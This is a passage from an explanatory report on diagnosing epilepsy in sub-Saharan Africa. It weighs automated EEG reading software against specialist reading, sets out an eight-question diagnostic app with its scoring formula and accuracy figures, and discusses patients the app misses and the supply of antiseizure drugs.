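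The little evidence on automated reading in Africa suggests caution. In Guinea-Bissau and Nigeria, researchers trained programs on low-cost EEGs to distinguish people with epilepsy from those without it. The programs had areas under the curve of 0.85 and 0.78 when tested on new people from the same country, but only 0.62 and 0.64 when each was tested in the other country, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. SCORE-AI was trained on far more recordings and may work better across countries, but that needs checking in each new setting. *Bridging the epilepsy diagnostic gap* (Otte, van der Maas and van Diessen, 2019) followed this work with a deep-learning prototype for EEG testing without an expert.

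Sen and colleagues describe a more modest design, the AGENDA headset, which researchers and people with epilepsy in five countries helped develop. Local workshops could print several of its parts, including the electrodes. Its program only has to classify discharges as generalised or confined to one region.

### Is an imperfect reader better than none?

Supporters of automated reading can fairly argue that an error rate too high for Oslo may be acceptable in a district that has no EEG reader. Suppose 1,000 people have attacks of uncertain cause and 200 of them have epilepsy. In the second of the invented clinics described earlier, SCORE-AI flagged 43% of people with epilepsy and 2% of the others. At those rates it would identify 86 people with epilepsy and wrongly flag 16 without it. If nobody would otherwise receive treatment, the benefit to the 86 seems to outweigh the harm to the 16.

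The program's value depends heavily on its false-positive rate, though. If poor recordings raised that rate from 2% to 10% of people without epilepsy, the program would wrongly flag 80 people, almost as many as it helped.

Each of those errors would also do more lasting harm than it would in a rich country. The misdiagnosed patients in the American studies eventually reached an epilepsy centre, where a specialist reread their EEGs. In a country without neurologists, a patient could take an unnecessary drug for life, at a cost the family can hardly afford, and a patient whose real problem is a heart condition may never find out. Ryvlin and colleagues note that many communities still attribute epilepsy to supernatural causes and that people diagnosed with it can lose schooling, work and social acceptance.

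A false negative might be even more dangerous if health workers misunderstood it. Convulsions were the main reason for 72% of the EEGs in Kenya, yet 78% of the readable ones showed no discharges. Some of those patients did not have epilepsy, but many probably did. Even if a program read every EEG correctly, a nurse who stopped treating people with convulsions because their EEGs were normal would do great harm. Any clinic that uses automated EEG should therefore have a rule that a normal result is never a reason to withhold or stop treatment.

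Comparing software with no reading at all also favours the software too much, because recordings can be sent to specialists elsewhere. Specialists on another continent have already read EEGs from Guinea. One specialist spending ten minutes on each of the 2,162 Kenyan recordings would finish in about nine weeks of full-time work.

Serving the whole region would be harder. If sub-Saharan Africa, with about 1.25 billion people, recorded routine EEGs at the American rate, it would produce about 2.6 million a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 250 full-time specialists, equal to a third of all the region's neurologists. If specialists checked only the roughly one quarter in which software reported discharges, about 65 would be enough. They could catch many of the false positives before a patient started years of treatment. No one would notice the discharges the software missed,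 but under the rule above, those patients would be no worse off than without an EEG.

That plan needs money, and it needs readers who answer reliably for years, which a research project cannot guarantee. Still, it is more realistic than an unsupervised program or nothing.

### Eight questions instead of an EEG

Health workers can often recognise epilepsy without any EEG. Davis Jones, Kariuki and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a diagnostic aid for convulsive epilepsy*, turned eight yes-or-no questions into a free phone app. They chose the questions from about 170 items of information on 4,097 people in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Ghana and South Africa. Each "yes" adds a weight to the score:

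| Question about the episodes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Have you ever wet yourself? | +3.00 |
| Does your body stiffen? | +2.29 |
| Do you have stomach ache beforehand? | +2.13 |
| Have you ever bitten your tongue? | +2.10 |
| Has anyone said that you appear dazed? | +1.82 |
| Do you see odd things, such as flashes, beforehand? | +1.81 |
| Do you lose contact with your surroundings? | +1.66 |
| Does anything bring the episodes on? | −3.04 |

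The probability *P* of convulsive epilepsy follows from

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = −2.58 + the sum of the weights

and the app reports that epilepsy is likely if *P* is at least 28%. Someone who faints at the sight of blood might lose contact with the surroundings and appear dazed. With the trigger, the score is −2.14 and the probability 11%. If the same person has not noticed what brings the attacks on, the probability is 71%. The last question therefore does much of the work of ruling epilepsy out. Without a trigger, a single "yes" to any of the other seven is enough for a positive result, so the app first asks two screening questions to exclude people who have had no suspicious episodes.

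Davis Jones and colleagues tested the questions on people attending a clinic in Kilifi and reported a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 82.4%. The percentages match 158 of 162 people with convulsive epilepsy and 56 of 68 without it, although the paper lists 84 people in the second group. Kilifi had supplied more of the training data than any other site, so the test used new patients from a place already in that data. Some of the patients already had a diagnosis, which may have helped them describe their seizures. When the researchers left Kilifi out of the training data and tested on the earlier survey there, sensitivity was 88.2% and specificity was 95.3%.

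Even the lower sensitivity is much higher than that of a first EEG, because many people with epilepsy show no discharges on their first recording. For someone with convulsions, a few good questions are a better first test than an EEG, and they need no electricity, gel or internet connection.

Questionnaires also produce false positives. Davis Jones and colleagues expect about 24% of people who screen positive on the questions to have convulsive epilepsy. If the app performed as it did in Kilifi, it would correctly flag 232 of every 1,000 such people and wrongly flag 134. *Low prevalence of epilepsy and onchocerciasis* reports that in a Nigerian survey of the general population, only 4 of the 43 people who answered "yes" to at least one of five different questions had epilepsy. Health workers should therefore ask such questions of people who come with attacks, and take a fuller history before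 treating anyone.

The answers also mean different things in different places. Duta, Kariuki and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, fitted a separate model at each of the five African sites. Six of the eight questions counted towards epilepsy at some sites and against it at others. Only the questions about wetting and triggers counted the same way at every site. A model built in Kilifi had an area under the curve of 0.97 there but a median of 0.84 elsewhere. Models built on data from several sites generalised better, and the researchers suggest that resetting the threshold with local data may be enough to adapt a model to a new site.

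### The patients the questions miss

The app does not work for seizures without convulsions. A child with absence seizures may only stare for a few seconds, and an adult with focal seizures may fumble and seem confused. Davis Jones and colleagues also left out children under six. They say psychogenic seizures need further work, so the app may well mistake some of them for epilepsy.

Clinics already seem to overlook patients who have absence seizures or focal seizures with loss of awareness. Toudou‐Daouda and Ibrahim‐Mamadou (2021), in *Clinical and etiological profile of epilepsy*, reviewed four years of records at a regional hospital in Niger where doctors without specialist training diagnosed epilepsy and nurses followed up the patients. Of 246 people, 95.1% were recorded as having generalised convulsions and the rest as having focal seizures in which they stayed aware. The records contained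 neither of the other two types, though it is very unlikely that nobody in the area had them.

EEG could help this group most, particularly children. In the Kenyan study, 32% of recordings from children aged 4 to 11 showed discharges, compared with 14% of those from adults aged 19 to 50. But autoSCORE missed a larger share of abnormal EEGs in young patients than in adults. An EEG also helps only if someone suspects that a staring child might be having seizures, so teachers and nurses would need to know what to look for.

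### Drugs after the diagnosis

A correct diagnosis does little good without a steady supply of antiseizure drugs. Sokolov and colleagues found that the supply in Guinea was sporadic, and their patients took the drugs only intermittently. Ryvlin and colleagues report unreliable supplies and high costs in poor countries generally.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people with epilepsy reach a clinic, the clinic recognises 80% of them, and half of those recognised can get and afford a drug. Then 20% receive treatment. Perfect diagnosis would raise this to 25%, while a perfect drug supply would raise it to 40%. The real shares vary by district, but where health workers already recognise most convulsive epilepsy, a ministry with little money should secure drugs before buying EEG equipment.

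The usefulness of an EEG also depends on which epilepsy drugs a clinic stocks. In Kilifi, the health centre and 12 dispensaries that Mbuba and colleagues describe stocked only phenobarbital, so an EEG that distinguished focal from generalised epilepsy could not have changed the prescription there. Phenobarbital does not work against absence seizures, so a child correctly diagnosed with them by EEG would still have had to go to the district hospital, which stocked sodium valproate and two other drugs. A hospital like that is the sensible place for a mobile EEG, because its staff can act on more of the results.
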